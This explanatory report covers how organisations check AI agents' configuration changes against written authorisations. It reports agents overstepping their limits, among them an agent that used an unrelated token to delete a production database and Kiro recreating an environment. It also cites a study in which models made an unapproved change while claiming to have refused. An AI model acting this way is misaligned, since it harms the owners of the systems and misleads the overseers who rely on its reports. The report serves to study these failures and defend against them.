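# Checking that configuration changes made by AI agents match what was authorised, and what such checks miss

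## What a post-change check compares

In a post-change check, an organisation reads a device's settings after a change and compares them with the change it authorised. Administrators did this long before AI, mostly to catch a command that had failed or a machine that was off at the time. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out changes through software tools, now make some of these changes. They patch, reconfigure and repair endpoints, which are laptops, servers, routers and any other managed devices whose settings an organisation can change remotely. An agent can choose a change that nobody wrote down beforehand, so it is no longer obvious what the settings should match.

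### How a device gets its settings from a distance

A company with thousands of laptops runs a management server, and each laptop runs software that accepts settings from that server. A small reporting program on the laptop sends back telemetry, the measurements and status reports from which the central systems know anything about the machine at all. (Many vendors call the reporting program an "agent", a usage that has nothing to do with AI.)

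An administrator can send the laptop either a list of commands to run in order or a declaration, which describes the finished state and leaves the steps to software. Microsoft's Desired State Configuration, a tool for Windows, Linux and macOS, works from declarations. Its Get operation reads the current value of a setting, and Test compares that value with the declared one. Set, which most components support, writes the declared value. The simplest post-change check is a second Get after the Set. If the device already matches the declaration, repeating this loop of operations changes nothing, so administrators can run it often. *Controllers*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of servers, compares this kind of loop to a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the temperature someone has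 set.

A Windows laptop can check and correct its own settings. Microsoft's *Windows declared configuration protocol overview* describes a protocol in which the server sends all the setting names and values for a given purpose in one batch, and software on the laptop applies them. Every four hours by default, the laptop compares its current settings with the batch. If it finds drift, meaning a difference that arose outside the approved process, it applies the batch again. If missing data prevents this, it marks the batch as drifted and contacts the server.

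This mechanism is useful, but it compares the device only with the declaration. If an agent writes the wrong value into the declaration, the laptop will apply that value and pass its own test. If a technician then corrects the value by hand on the laptop, the laptop will restore the wrong one within four hours.

A single setting can also have more than one value at once. *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018), an internet standard for managing network devices, distinguishes the value someone configured from the value the device is using. The two may differ because of the hardware, other devices, or the time a change takes to reach every component. The intended configuration is what the system attempts to apply, and the applied configuration is what is actively in use. The operational state consists of the applied configuration plus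 read-only status information and statistics. A deleted setting can stay in force until the device releases the connections or memory that depended on it. Some network operators had reported that they needed to retrieve the configuration a device had successfully applied, since it could contain more or less than they had written.

The change record is a written statement, made before the change, of what the agent may alter, where, when and to what value. The requested state is the set of settings the agent sent, which may differ from the record. The observed state is what the check reads from the device or from a database about it. The true state is how the device is actually configured, which people can learn only through observation.

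### When an agent makes the choice

Conventional automation follows rules of the form "if X happens, then do Y" (TechTarget, *Is it time to adopt autonomous endpoint management software?*), while newer autonomous tools do not need a person to define every repair in advance. Microsoft makes the same distinction between scripts and SRE Agent, its AI system for running cloud services. A script runs the same action regardless of context, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra computing capacity in another, depending on what its investigation found. The agent can take any action available through the command line of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

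Someone can read a script before it runs, list the settings it could alter, and check exactly those settings afterwards. An agent could alter any setting its permissions allow, so a check that reads only the setting people expected to change will confirm that setting but miss anything else the agent did.

One remedy is to require an administrator's approval before the agent acts, as Microsoft's review mode does. Microsoft also offers an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. Autonomous mode is the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks.

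Endpoint management vendors sell the same freedom for laptops and servers. Tanium, whose software manages about 36 million endpoints, introduced Atlas in June 2026. According to ASCII.jp's *パッチ適用サイクルを30日から10分に短縮できるか？* (2026), an account of the company's November conference, Atlas takes a vulnerability's identifier, works out a fix without human help and, if the customer has given permission, applies it directly. It changes a few devices first, and it halts and reverses the change if trouble appears. The check between stages is a verification gate, meaning that its result decides whether the next step may go ahead. Customers can have a person confirm the change or keep the whole process automatic. Help Net Security's *Tanium expands autonomous security across AI, exposure management and SecOps* (2026) reports the company's assurance that Atlas stays "within limits operators define", but it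 is harder for an operator to confirm that it has done so.

Automox, another endpoint management company, uses AI differently. It has AI draft configuration changes for flaws that have no patch yet, but its staff review and test each one, and customers choose which to run, on which devices and when, according to Help Net Security's *Automox Mitigation Worklets cut endpoint exposure to unpatchable flaws*. Each change is therefore on a list before it reaches any laptop.

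### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

The number of changes has grown fast. In October 2025 Microsoft released 170 patches, a record at the time according to Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025). In October 2026 it fixed 1,411 flaws, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of these flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) noted the strain on corporate security teams, which often have to test updates individually before deploying them.

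Patching is somewhat less urgent than the raw counts suggest. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) quotes an executive at the software company Ivanti, who said that of some 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued across all vendors in 2026, only 217 had by November joined the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. A team that patches those first can take more time over the rest. But attackers can also study a published fix to learn what it repairs, and teams do face pressure to hand the work to something faster than a person.

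Outages over about six days in mid-November 2026 showed how much disruption a bad change can cause, whoever makes it. They hit Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, Chase, Workday, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reported that every affected organisation denied a hack and, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that in most cases a system upgrade had gone wrong. The evidence on individual outages is less complete. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) traced the FAA's failure, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, to a router, but gave no cause for the NSA's. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. It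 also cited a *Washington Sun* report that the NSA and bank chief executives had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame.

None of these accounts attributes a faulty change to an AI agent. As far as is known, AI contributed earlier, by finding flaws faster than staff could test the fixes, though Forlini leaves open how far AI recommendations influenced what people approved. The outages are therefore good evidence that hurried changes break things, but not evidence about AI agents.

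For agents, the evidence so far is a forecast by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that agents will successfully handle many routine incidents, then meet one they can't handle, try to repair it anyway, and make it worse before any person gets involved. He bases this on the general behaviour of complex control systems and on a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals by means no human colleague would have thought reasonable. This is an argument from analogy, but it depends on agents having permission to act without anyone checking until afterwards, and at least one product already allows that by default.

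### Three questions inside "did it work?"

A company with 10,000 laptops might authorise an agent to turn off SMBv1 on the 2,000 laptops in its finance department, between 20:00 and 24:00, and to change nothing else. SMBv1 is the first version of Server Message Block, the protocol Windows computers use to share files, and it has serious security weaknesses. Windows 11 does not install it by default but Windows 10 Pro does, so an older fleet can easily still have it. The change is meant to close a route for attackers while leaving finance staff able to work.

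SMBv1 has a server component, which lets other machines open files on the laptop, and a client component, which lets the laptop open files on other machines. According to Microsoft's *How to detect, enable and disable SMBv1, SMBv2, and SMBv3 in Windows*, one command turns off the server component without a restart. Turning off the client component takes separate edits to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, and then a restart. The simplest command for checking SMBv1's status reads only the server setting.

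Suppose that at 21:00 the agent sends the server command to all 2,000 laptops, then runs the status command, which returns "off" for every one. Whether the change worked depends on which of three questions the company is asking.

- Did the device take the requested state? Yes. The agent sent "off" for the server component and the laptop returns "off".
- Was that state within the change record? Yes. The agent altered part of SMBv1, on finance laptops, during the permitted hours. It did less than the company wanted and nothing that the company had ruled out.
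- Does the state serve the purpose of the change? No. Each laptop can still connect to another machine over SMBv1, so half of the weakness remains.

Small variations in the same evening's work give other combinations.

| What happened on one finance laptop | Took the requested state? | Within the change record? | Serves the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turned off the server component at 21:00 and left the client alone | Yes | Yes | No |
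| The agent turned off both components and restarted the laptop, but at 00:40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent sent both changes at 21:00, but the laptop never restarted | No | Yes | No |
| At 21:00 the agent turned off both components with a restart, and also tried and failed to turn off the newer SMBv3 | No | No | Yes |

The settings don't show that the restart was late. A reading the next morning would show SMBv1 fully off, and only a record of when the change happened would reveal that the agent had worked outside its hours. The failed attempt on SMBv3 is even harder to detect, because the laptop ends up exactly as the company wanted. To learn that the agent overstepped, someone has to compare the change record with what the agent sent as well as with the laptop's current settings.

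A check can go wrong even on the narrowest question. On the laptop that never restarted, the registry already holds the new values, but Windows is still using the old client component. A check that reads the registry and reports a match has produced a false pass, which is a match reported when the true state is wrong. The opposite error is a false alarm, a mismatch reported when the true state is right. This might happen if the check read a central database that did not yet have the laptop's new settings. Some of the 2,000 laptops will also be switched off at 23:00, and the check should record these as unknown rather than as passes or failures. A company that counts them as passes may leave SMBv1 running on them without realising it.

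The instruction to touch nothing else covers the 8,000 laptops outside the finance department and every other setting on the 2,000 inside it. Reading one setting on those 2,000 laptops can't show whether anything else changed.

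## Recording what the agent is authorised to change

Before 20:00, the company in the SMBv1 example has to write down what the agent may change, so that it can later check whether the agent changed something it shouldn't have. A manager who writes this the next morning, after seeing the results, can describe almost any outcome as intended.

The agent shouldn't have the final say on what the record contains. If it misreads its instructions, it will record the misreading and then act on it, and the check will report a match. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the decision about what an agent may touch must be made outside the agent. The system it evaluates makes that decision in advance from the task description, so an agent that goes wrong midway can't influence it.

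An agent's own report of what it did cannot replace a record. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine AI models on simulated customer-service and IT tasks and compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for sign-off from a change advisory board, the group that approves changes to a company's systems. One family of models made the change anyway but said it had refused. Anyone grading those runs from the transcripts would have counted them as safe refusals.

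An agent can still draft the record, which is often sensible when the agent worked out the fix, but someone else has to approve the draft and store it where the agent can't edit it. When an agent runs without case-by-case approval, as in Microsoft's autonomous mode, the company needs a standing record, written in advance, that covers a whole class of repairs.

### The fields of a change record

For the SMBv1 change, the record could look like this.

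| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Devices | The 2,000 laptops on the finance list as saved at 17:00, by serial number |
| Settings | The SMBv1 server component and the SMBv1 client component |
| Permitted values | Off for both, and in force after a restart |
| Time window | 20:00 to 24:00 this evening, restarts included |
| Preconditions | The laptop is reachable, nobody is signed in, and nothing has used SMBv1 on it in the past 30 days |
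| Conditions that must stay true | SMBv2 and SMBv3 stay on, and the laptop can open a test file on the finance file server |
| Tolerated side effects | One restart, a new start-up time, new log entries, newer virus definitions |
| Expiry | On each laptop, once it has restarted with both components off; on all of them, at 24:00 |
| Everything else | Unchanged on the 2,000 laptops since the reading at 19:45; no action by the agent on the other 8,000 |

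The devices field holds a saved list because the set of devices in "the finance department" can change. If someone joins the department at 21:00, their laptop may be added to the group in the management server, and the agent and the check could then use different lists.

Preconditions specify when the agent should leave a laptop alone. For example, an old office scanner may still send documents to a laptop over SMBv1, and the company would want to know that before the agent cuts the scanner off. The conditions that must stay true also apply during and after the change. They reflect the record's purpose most directly, because the company wants finance staff to be able to work the next morning.

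Expiry ends the agent's authorisation to change a machine once its work there is done, even if the time window is still open. If the agent finishes with a laptop at 21:10 and the window closes at midnight, a change it makes there at 23:00 is not authorised. A laptop that was switched off all evening needs a new authorisation, because otherwise the agent may change it days later under the old one.

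### Everything not named stays as it was

People most often leave out the last row. Without it, a check will catch changes the agent failed to make, such as disabling SMBv1 on a laptop, but miss changes it made without authorisation, such as turning off a firewall to get its command through.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents meet a goal but also make changes the user did not authorise. Each of its 201 tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, specifies the conditions that the finished state must meet and, separately, the changes the user authorised. The evaluation counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained unauthorised changes, which a check on the goal alone would have missed.

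That figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. On the clear requests alone, it was 4.1%. The tasks also contain deliberate traps, so we can't use either number to predict what would happen on a fleet of laptops. Khurdi's simulated IT work is closer to this report's subject, and the extra changes in it could be serious. In a task about service-level agreements, a small Mistral model damaged records outside the task in 12 of 16 runs, and in nine of those it deleted one.

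A company could instead try to list forbidden actions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in its tests of AI agents, where each task comes with an instruction, criteria for completion and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction. That works for measuring a known kind of overreach, but a company needs a record of what it authorised because it can't foresee every unauthorised action an agent might take.

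The general rule is also short. *Relational Network Verification* (2024) describes a way to specify network changes by comparing the old network with the new one. To move traffic from one path to another, an engineer states that traffic on the old path should now use the new path and that all other traffic should go where it went before. In one example, about ten lines specified a change that moved more than 100,000 traffic flows. "No change" is easy to write because it refers to the old state without describing it. Reading enough of each laptop to apply the rule takes far more work than writing it.

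The rule does need a "before". This can be a reading taken just before the change, such as the one at 19:45, or an approved baseline, meaning the settings the company has formally agreed its devices should have. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, which covers the settings of AI agents themselves, warns that drift detection "has nothing to compare against" if baselines are kept in a wiki or someone's command history. It recommends keeping them in version-controlled files that serve as the single source of truth.

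The company needs the 19:45 reading to work out what happened during the change, and the baseline to decide whether the laptop is now in an acceptable state. If a technician turned off the laptop's firewall last week, a comparison with the 19:45 reading would miss it, while a comparison with the baseline would reveal it but could lead the company to blame the agent. The company also has to update the baseline once it accepts the change. Otherwise a laptop that automatically restores its baseline settings may switch SMBv1 back on.

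### Permission and authorisation

An agent's credentials can give it permission to do things outside its authorisation, which is what someone asked it to do. Zhang and colleagues built their tests around this difference. For instance, an agent could delete the files in its workspace even though deleting them wasn't part of its task. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

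Companies usually grant permission by type of operation. The standard unit of permission for software acting on someone's account is a scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a payment service, where a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a scope for reading files, which doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant or that access should expire when the task is done.

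In the SMBv1 example, a credential that can turn off SMBv1 on a laptop can very likely turn off SMBv3 too. The company should issue a credential that works only on the 2,000 finance laptops and only for four hours. This enforces the limits on devices and time, but the limits on settings, values and side effects still depend on the record.

In an incident at Amazon in mid-December 2025, the permissions were wrong, and it is still unclear what was authorised. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times' account, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, allowed the company's Kiro AI coding tool to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS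 treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks before acting. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

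The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference had been removed by the time the meeting took place. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

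The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the Financial Times' sources describe how Kiro came to try. Neither account includes what the engineers asked Kiro to do. Deletion was arguably within the request, however unwise, if they asked Kiro to fix the environment by whatever means it thought best, but not if they asked for one small repair. A change record would have shown what they asked for.

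The PocketOS case leaves much less doubt. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, recounted what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. Railway's system accepted it for the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the production database was gone within nine seconds.

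The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and hadn't checked. The model produced this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the logged command.

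In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The token had the widest access Railway offers, "more access than the work required". Crane had written that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. 6abc reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides confirmed Railway later recovered the data. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

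The token permitted the deletion, but nobody had authorised it. With a record for the staging task, including its "everything else" row, any check that also read production would have shown that the deletion was unauthorised. The check would still have come too late to stop the deletion, which took nine seconds, but a narrower token would have blocked it. The case also suggests that the record should list which credentials the agent may use, since this agent used one that nobody had given it for the task.

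### Turning a request into conditions a check can test

Most requests start as a sentence, such as "turn off SMBv1 on the finance laptops tonight", which somebody has to convert into a list of conditions. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Cisco and the telecoms company Swisscom in which AI agents do this for network changes.

In Aether, an engineer describes the intended change in a ticket. One agent uses a map of the current network to work out which devices and traffic the change could affect. Another agent writes a test plan from the description and that assessment. A person or a separate automated tool prepares the change itself. A further agent runs the tests on a digital twin, a software model of the network loaded with the proposed settings. A person reads the results and decides whether to deploy the change. All of this happens before any real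 router changes, but a change record also needs conditions of the kind Aether tests.

One test case for Aether replays a past incident at a major internet provider. Engineers had moved a summary route, a single entry that stands for many addresses, from one router to another. The new router lacked some of the routes behind the summary, so it dropped half the traffic flows. A generic connection test would have passed about half the time. Aether's agents used the stated intent to derive more exact tests, which checked that the summary was present and that certain specific routes were absent.

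Auge and colleagues first tried Aether on eight synthetic scenarios. Each scenario had one sound change and one faulty change, and they tested each change ten times with each of four wordings of the request. Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes. Its precision, the share of blocked changes that were faulty, was 64%. Since sound and faulty changes were equally common, these figures imply that it also blocked roughly half of the sound ones. Any failed test counted as a block, so Aether may have blocked some faulty changes for the wrong reason. Precision rose to 89% when the researchers counted only the test aimed at the main fault. Aether did worst on a router maintenance job with a broken backup path, where it caught 60% of the faulty changes.

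They then replayed two real incidents on a laboratory copy of the provider's network with 25 routers. Aether rejected the faulty change every time, with a precision of 57% in one case and 90% in the other. The test plans covered 92% and 96% of the experts' requirements on average. In the summary route case, 11% of runs left out the test that certain routes were *not* advertised, so agents, like people, can forget to specify what should be absent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better. Two incidents are too few to show how such a system would perform on others.

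If the translation omits a condition, the check will pass a change that breaks it, and if the translation invents a condition, the check can raise a false alarm. Picking the wrong target is worse. For example, a company might have finance departments in two countries, and the agent might pick the wrong one. If the same agent writes both the change and the conditions, the change will pass the check even though it applies to the wrong laptops. Aether reduces this risk because someone else prepares the change, but the change and the conditions still start from the same ticket.

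The person who approves the change should therefore read the lists of conditions and devices as well as the sentence they came from. In the standard process that Auge and colleagues describe, a change advisory board reviews both the intent and the test plan before anyone develops the change.

Ambiguity is best cleared up at this stage, because agents can't be relied on to raise it later. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that models instructed to ask about unclear requests still made changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and the tasks that prompted a question may have differed in other ways.

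### How much the record should allow

A record that reads "fix file-sharing weaknesses on company laptops" would authorise the agent to turn off SMBv3 on all 10,000 machines. The check would pass, even though nobody in finance could open a shared file. A record that allowed no side effects would be too strict. Windows laptops write logs and fetch virus definitions all evening regardless of what an agent does, so all 2,000 could raise a false alarm. After closing several hundred false alarms, staff would probably close the real one too.

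The company loses little by making the record strict about devices and values, since the agent has no good reason to go beyond them. The record should allow more leeway for side effects, but each entry should be specific. For example, "newer virus definitions" is safe enough, but "changes to the antivirus software" would also cover turning it off. To find out which side effects to list, staff can make the authorised change by hand on a few spare laptops and note everything else that changes. Khurdi's comparison likewise ignores a fixed list of database columns that vary from run to run, such as timestamps, and examines the rest.

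Standing records are harder to get right. An agent that meets an unforeseen fault at 03:00 may need to alter something that nobody listed. Under a narrow record, it has to stop and wake someone while the fault persists. A reasonable compromise is to allow more actions that the company can easily undo, such as restarting a service, and to require fresh approval for deletions. Even then, some actions are only technically reversible. Khurdi points out that when an agent pushes a change past an approval board, someone can reset the database field afterwards, but the board still never approved the change.

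## Checking the data on which the agent decides

The change record for the SMBv1 job lists 2,000 laptops by serial number. Those numbers come from the company's inventory, a database of the machines it owns, where they are and who uses them. If the inventory is wrong, the record will be too, and an agent that follows the record exactly will change the wrong machines.

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 listed laptops have moved to other departments without anyone updating their entries, and 100 laptops that finance staff use are missing from the list. The finance department then has 2,040 laptops, and the list contains 1,940 of them. The agent turns off SMBv1 on all 2,000 listed machines and restarts them well before midnight. A check that takes its targets from the same list finds SMBv1 off on all 2,000 and reports 100% success.

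| Laptops | Number | What the agent did | What the check reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In finance and on the list | 1,940 | Turned off SMBv1, as the company wanted | Match |
| In another department but still on the list | 60 | Turned off SMBv1, which nobody wanted | Match |
| In finance but missing from the list | 100 | Nothing | Nothing, because it never reads them |

Every reading in this check is accurate, and even the 60 misplaced laptops match the change record, because it lists their serial numbers. But the change has not achieved its purpose. A hundred finance laptops can still use SMBv1, and 60 people elsewhere have lost it, perhaps along with access to an old scanner that their team depends on. The precondition that nothing has used SMBv1 in the past 30 days would protect a scanner used weekly, but not one used once a quarter.

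The agent and the check both used the list saved at 17:00, so they covered the same laptops but also shared the list's mistakes. Running the inventory query again at midnight wouldn't help, because the inventory entries would still be wrong.

Comparing totals is a weak check. If payroll shows 2,040 finance employees with laptops, the gap is 2%, which somebody could put down to new starters. Had 60 laptops been missing from the list instead of 100, the totals would have matched despite 120 errors. The company has to compare the lists machine by machine, or at least take samples. If staff ask 50 randomly chosen finance employees for their laptops' serial numbers, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one machine that the list lacks. If they pick 50 serial numbers at random from the list and find out who uses each laptop, they have about a 79% chance of finding at least one that has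 moved. They need both samples, because each reveals only one kind of error. The work takes perhaps a day and can be done before the agent changes anything.

### How collection goes wrong

Some laptops never enter an inventory, because a department bought them on its own or because nobody installed the reporting software. Others are in the inventory, but their records are out of date. If the reporting software crashes, the database may keep a laptop's last report for months, and the old values look just like current ones unless the agent also reads the date. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated evidence among the failures that AI agents introduce when they run networks and IT systems.

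An agent can misinterpret a label even when the label is accurate. For example, "Department: finance" may record which department paid for a laptop rather than which one uses it.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on bad data. It examines the reports that engineers wrote after every major outage between 2019 and 2024 on one cloud company's wide area network, which links sites over long distances. Krentsel and colleagues identify the network as Google's in a conference presentation. A central program, called the controller, chooses the routes that traffic takes and typically revises them every few minutes. Its two inputs are the topology, a map of the network's links and how much traffic each can carry, and the demand, a table of how much traffic needs to travel from each entry point to each exit.

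Inputs that didn't reflect the current state of the network caused more than a third of the outages, more than any other root cause did. In those outages, the controller worked correctly but with the wrong data.

That share comes from one company. Engineers at other cloud providers told Krentsel and colleagues informally that they had the same problem, but an older study of more than 100 Google outages did not report wrong inputs as the leading cause. Krentsel and colleagues suspect that operators have since fixed many of the earlier leading causes.

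The errors entered the data at several points. In one outage, the software that assembles the topology didn't wait for every router to answer, and passed on a map with links missing. An inventory has the same fault if someone exports it while one office's laptops are still uploading their reports. In another case, a router bug sent certain messages twice, and one copy, at random, gave the number of packets received as zero, so the control software treated working connections as faulty and removed them from the map. Other router bugs delayed reports or changed the format of a value, such as from text to a number, which left the software with wrong or missing readings.

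Data can also be correct when collected but wrong by the time it is used. Before one outage, Google's servers measured their demand correctly, but a fault then throttled the traffic as it left them, so the controller planned routes for traffic that never entered the network.

Wrong labels caused outages too. Engineers mark a router as "drained" when the controller should send no traffic through it. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an outage in which a faulty rule marked a series of routers as drained although they could carry traffic. The remaining routers became congested.

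*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that outsiders can also write to some of the telemetry that agents read. An attacker may therefore have planted what looks like an ordinary log entry.

In October 2026 Axonius, which sells inventory software, announced AI agents that look for machines in an unexpected state and repair them. Help Net Security's *Axonius AI Workforce pairs asset intelligence with automated action* quotes Axonius's chief product officer, Moshe Ben Simon, as warning that an agent working from one vendor's incomplete view of a machine "is going to be wrong". Axonius combines data from more than 1,400 connections to other products, so Ben Simon has an interest in making the point. Combining sources should reveal many laptops that are missing from any single source, but when two sources disagree, somebody still has to decide which one to believe.

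### The Windows Server upgrades of November 2024

A misread label can do a lot of damage even without AI. On 1 November 2024, Microsoft released Windows Server 2025 and offered it as an optional upgrade for machines running the 2019 and 2022 versions. Within days, patching tools from other companies had automatically installed it on some servers without the administrators' approval.

Neowin's *Microsoft blamed for Windows 11 KB5044284 automatically upgrading Server 2022 to 2025* includes an account from one of those companies, Heimdal. A customer alerted Heimdal shortly after noon on 5 November, and Heimdal took about six hours to trace the cause. According to Heimdal, Microsoft's update service had mistakenly labelled the upgrade KB5044284, the number of an October update for Windows 11. Heimdal noticed that the upgrade's unique identifier didn't match the usual entries under that number.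 It estimated that the upgrade had affected about 7% of its customers and blocked KB5044284 on all the servers it managed.

Microsoft's *Windows Server 2025 known issues and notifications* attributes the fault to the patching tools. The data attached to the upgrade included the entry "DeploymentAction=OptionalInstallation", and Microsoft states that patching tools must interpret such upgrades as optional, not recommended. It also told customers to verify that their tools weren't configured to install new versions of Windows. A copy of Microsoft's November notices at BugZero shows that the company didn't consider it a mistake for Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 to share the number KB5044284, and that the two products would continue to share numbers.

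Patch My PC, which also sells patching software, examined the upgrade on a machine that had received the offer and sided with Microsoft. The upgrade was correctly classified as "Upgrade". A KB number refers to an article in Microsoft's knowledge base, and one article can cover several updates. This one covered four, only three of which appeared in Microsoft's public catalogue. But Patch My PC also found some fault with Microsoft, which, as far as its writer could tell, had announced this way of delivering server upgrades only in a video and offered no official public interface through which a tool maker could look up every update.

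On the label alone, the evidence favours Microsoft. Microsoft intended to use that number, and the data marked the upgrade as optional. But Microsoft had given a new operating system the same number as a routine monthly update, so a tool could plausibly confuse them.

The mistake was hard to undo. Windows 11 lets users return to the previous version for ten days after an upgrade, but Patch My PC notes that Server 2025 had no such option. Administrators had to restore a full backup or rebuild the machine, and certain kinds of licence were not valid for the upgraded servers. An employee of a small British business, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft admits users received unexpected upgrades to Windows Server 2025* (2024), had restored some servers from backups and expected to buy new licences for others.

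Suppose an AI agent's change record reads "install KB5044284 on the file servers". The agent installs the upgrade, and a check that looks for KB5044284 on each server reports a match. If the record also required the servers to stay on Windows Server 2022, a check against it would expose the error, but only after the upgrade, when it could be undone only by restoring from a backup.

The information that could have prevented the upgrade was available before installation. The record should therefore state what kind of update the company approved, such as a monthly security update for Windows Server 2022. The agent's software should compare that with the update's classification and unique identifier as well as its number. Microsoft paused the upgrade offer in the Windows Update settings while it worked with the tool makers. It marked the issue resolved on 14 April 2026, 17 months after opening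 it.

### Why fixed limits miss wrong data

Many companies test their data before software acts on it. Google's network had such tests, and the incomplete map got past them.

After a faulty update, some regional programs sent in their parts of the network map too early. Another program joined the parts into a map that lacked about a third of the capacity actually available. The controller found the best routes for the network on that map but couldn't fit all the traffic onto them. Traffic was throttled and the network became congested, even though it had enough capacity.

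One fixed test would have rejected an empty map, and another would have rejected a map with an empty region. This map passed because every region still had some capacity. According to Krentsel and colleagues, operators design most tests of this kind to exclude impossible values, such as more routers than the network contains. Most of the wrong inputs in the outages could have been true on another day.

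Google could have caught this error with a stricter limit, such as rejecting any map that had lost 20% of its capacity since the previous one. But that limit would also reject a correct map after an earthquake had cut a third of the links, when the controller most needed it. Operators told Krentsel and colleagues that such rules accumulate after each incident and need constant updating.

Fixed limits on an inventory have the same weakness. A company might refuse to start the SMBv1 job if the finance list is empty or has shrunk by more than 10% since the previous day. That check would catch a failed export but miss the 160 errors in the list of 2,000 laptops.

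### How CrossCheck compares inputs with measurements

A test must examine the network as well as the input to find a value that is plausible but false. Krentsel and colleagues built CrossCheck to do this. It collects raw measurements from the routers in its own database, without the combining that had introduced so many errors. Its core is about 350 lines of code, while the software that prepares the controller's inputs has millions.

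CrossCheck relies on the fact that traffic entering one end of a link has to come out at the other. In a healthy network, four rules hold:

- The two ends of a link agree on whether it is working.
- The bytes that one end sends equal the bytes that the other end receives.
- The total traffic entering a router equals the total leaving it.
- The traffic on a link equals the sum of the demands whose routes use that link.

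In practice, these rules hold only approximately. Routers drop some packets, their clocks differ slightly, and routes can change during a measurement. In two weeks of data from Google's network, the two ends of a link reported different statuses 0.02% of the time. Traffic into and out of a router matched to within 0.21% for 95% of routers, and traffic measured at the two ends of a link matched to within 4% for 95% of links. The rule about demand was the loosest. Expected and measured traffic agreed to within 5.6% on 75% of links and to within 15.3% on 95%.

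When the demand input doesn't match the routers' measurements, either could be wrong, so CrossCheck repairs the measurements before it checks the input. In the paper's example, links carrying 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic lead into router X, for a total of 200. Two other links carry 50 and 70 units away from it, for a total of 120. The remaining 80 units must leave on the link from X to router Y, whatever the counters on that link show.

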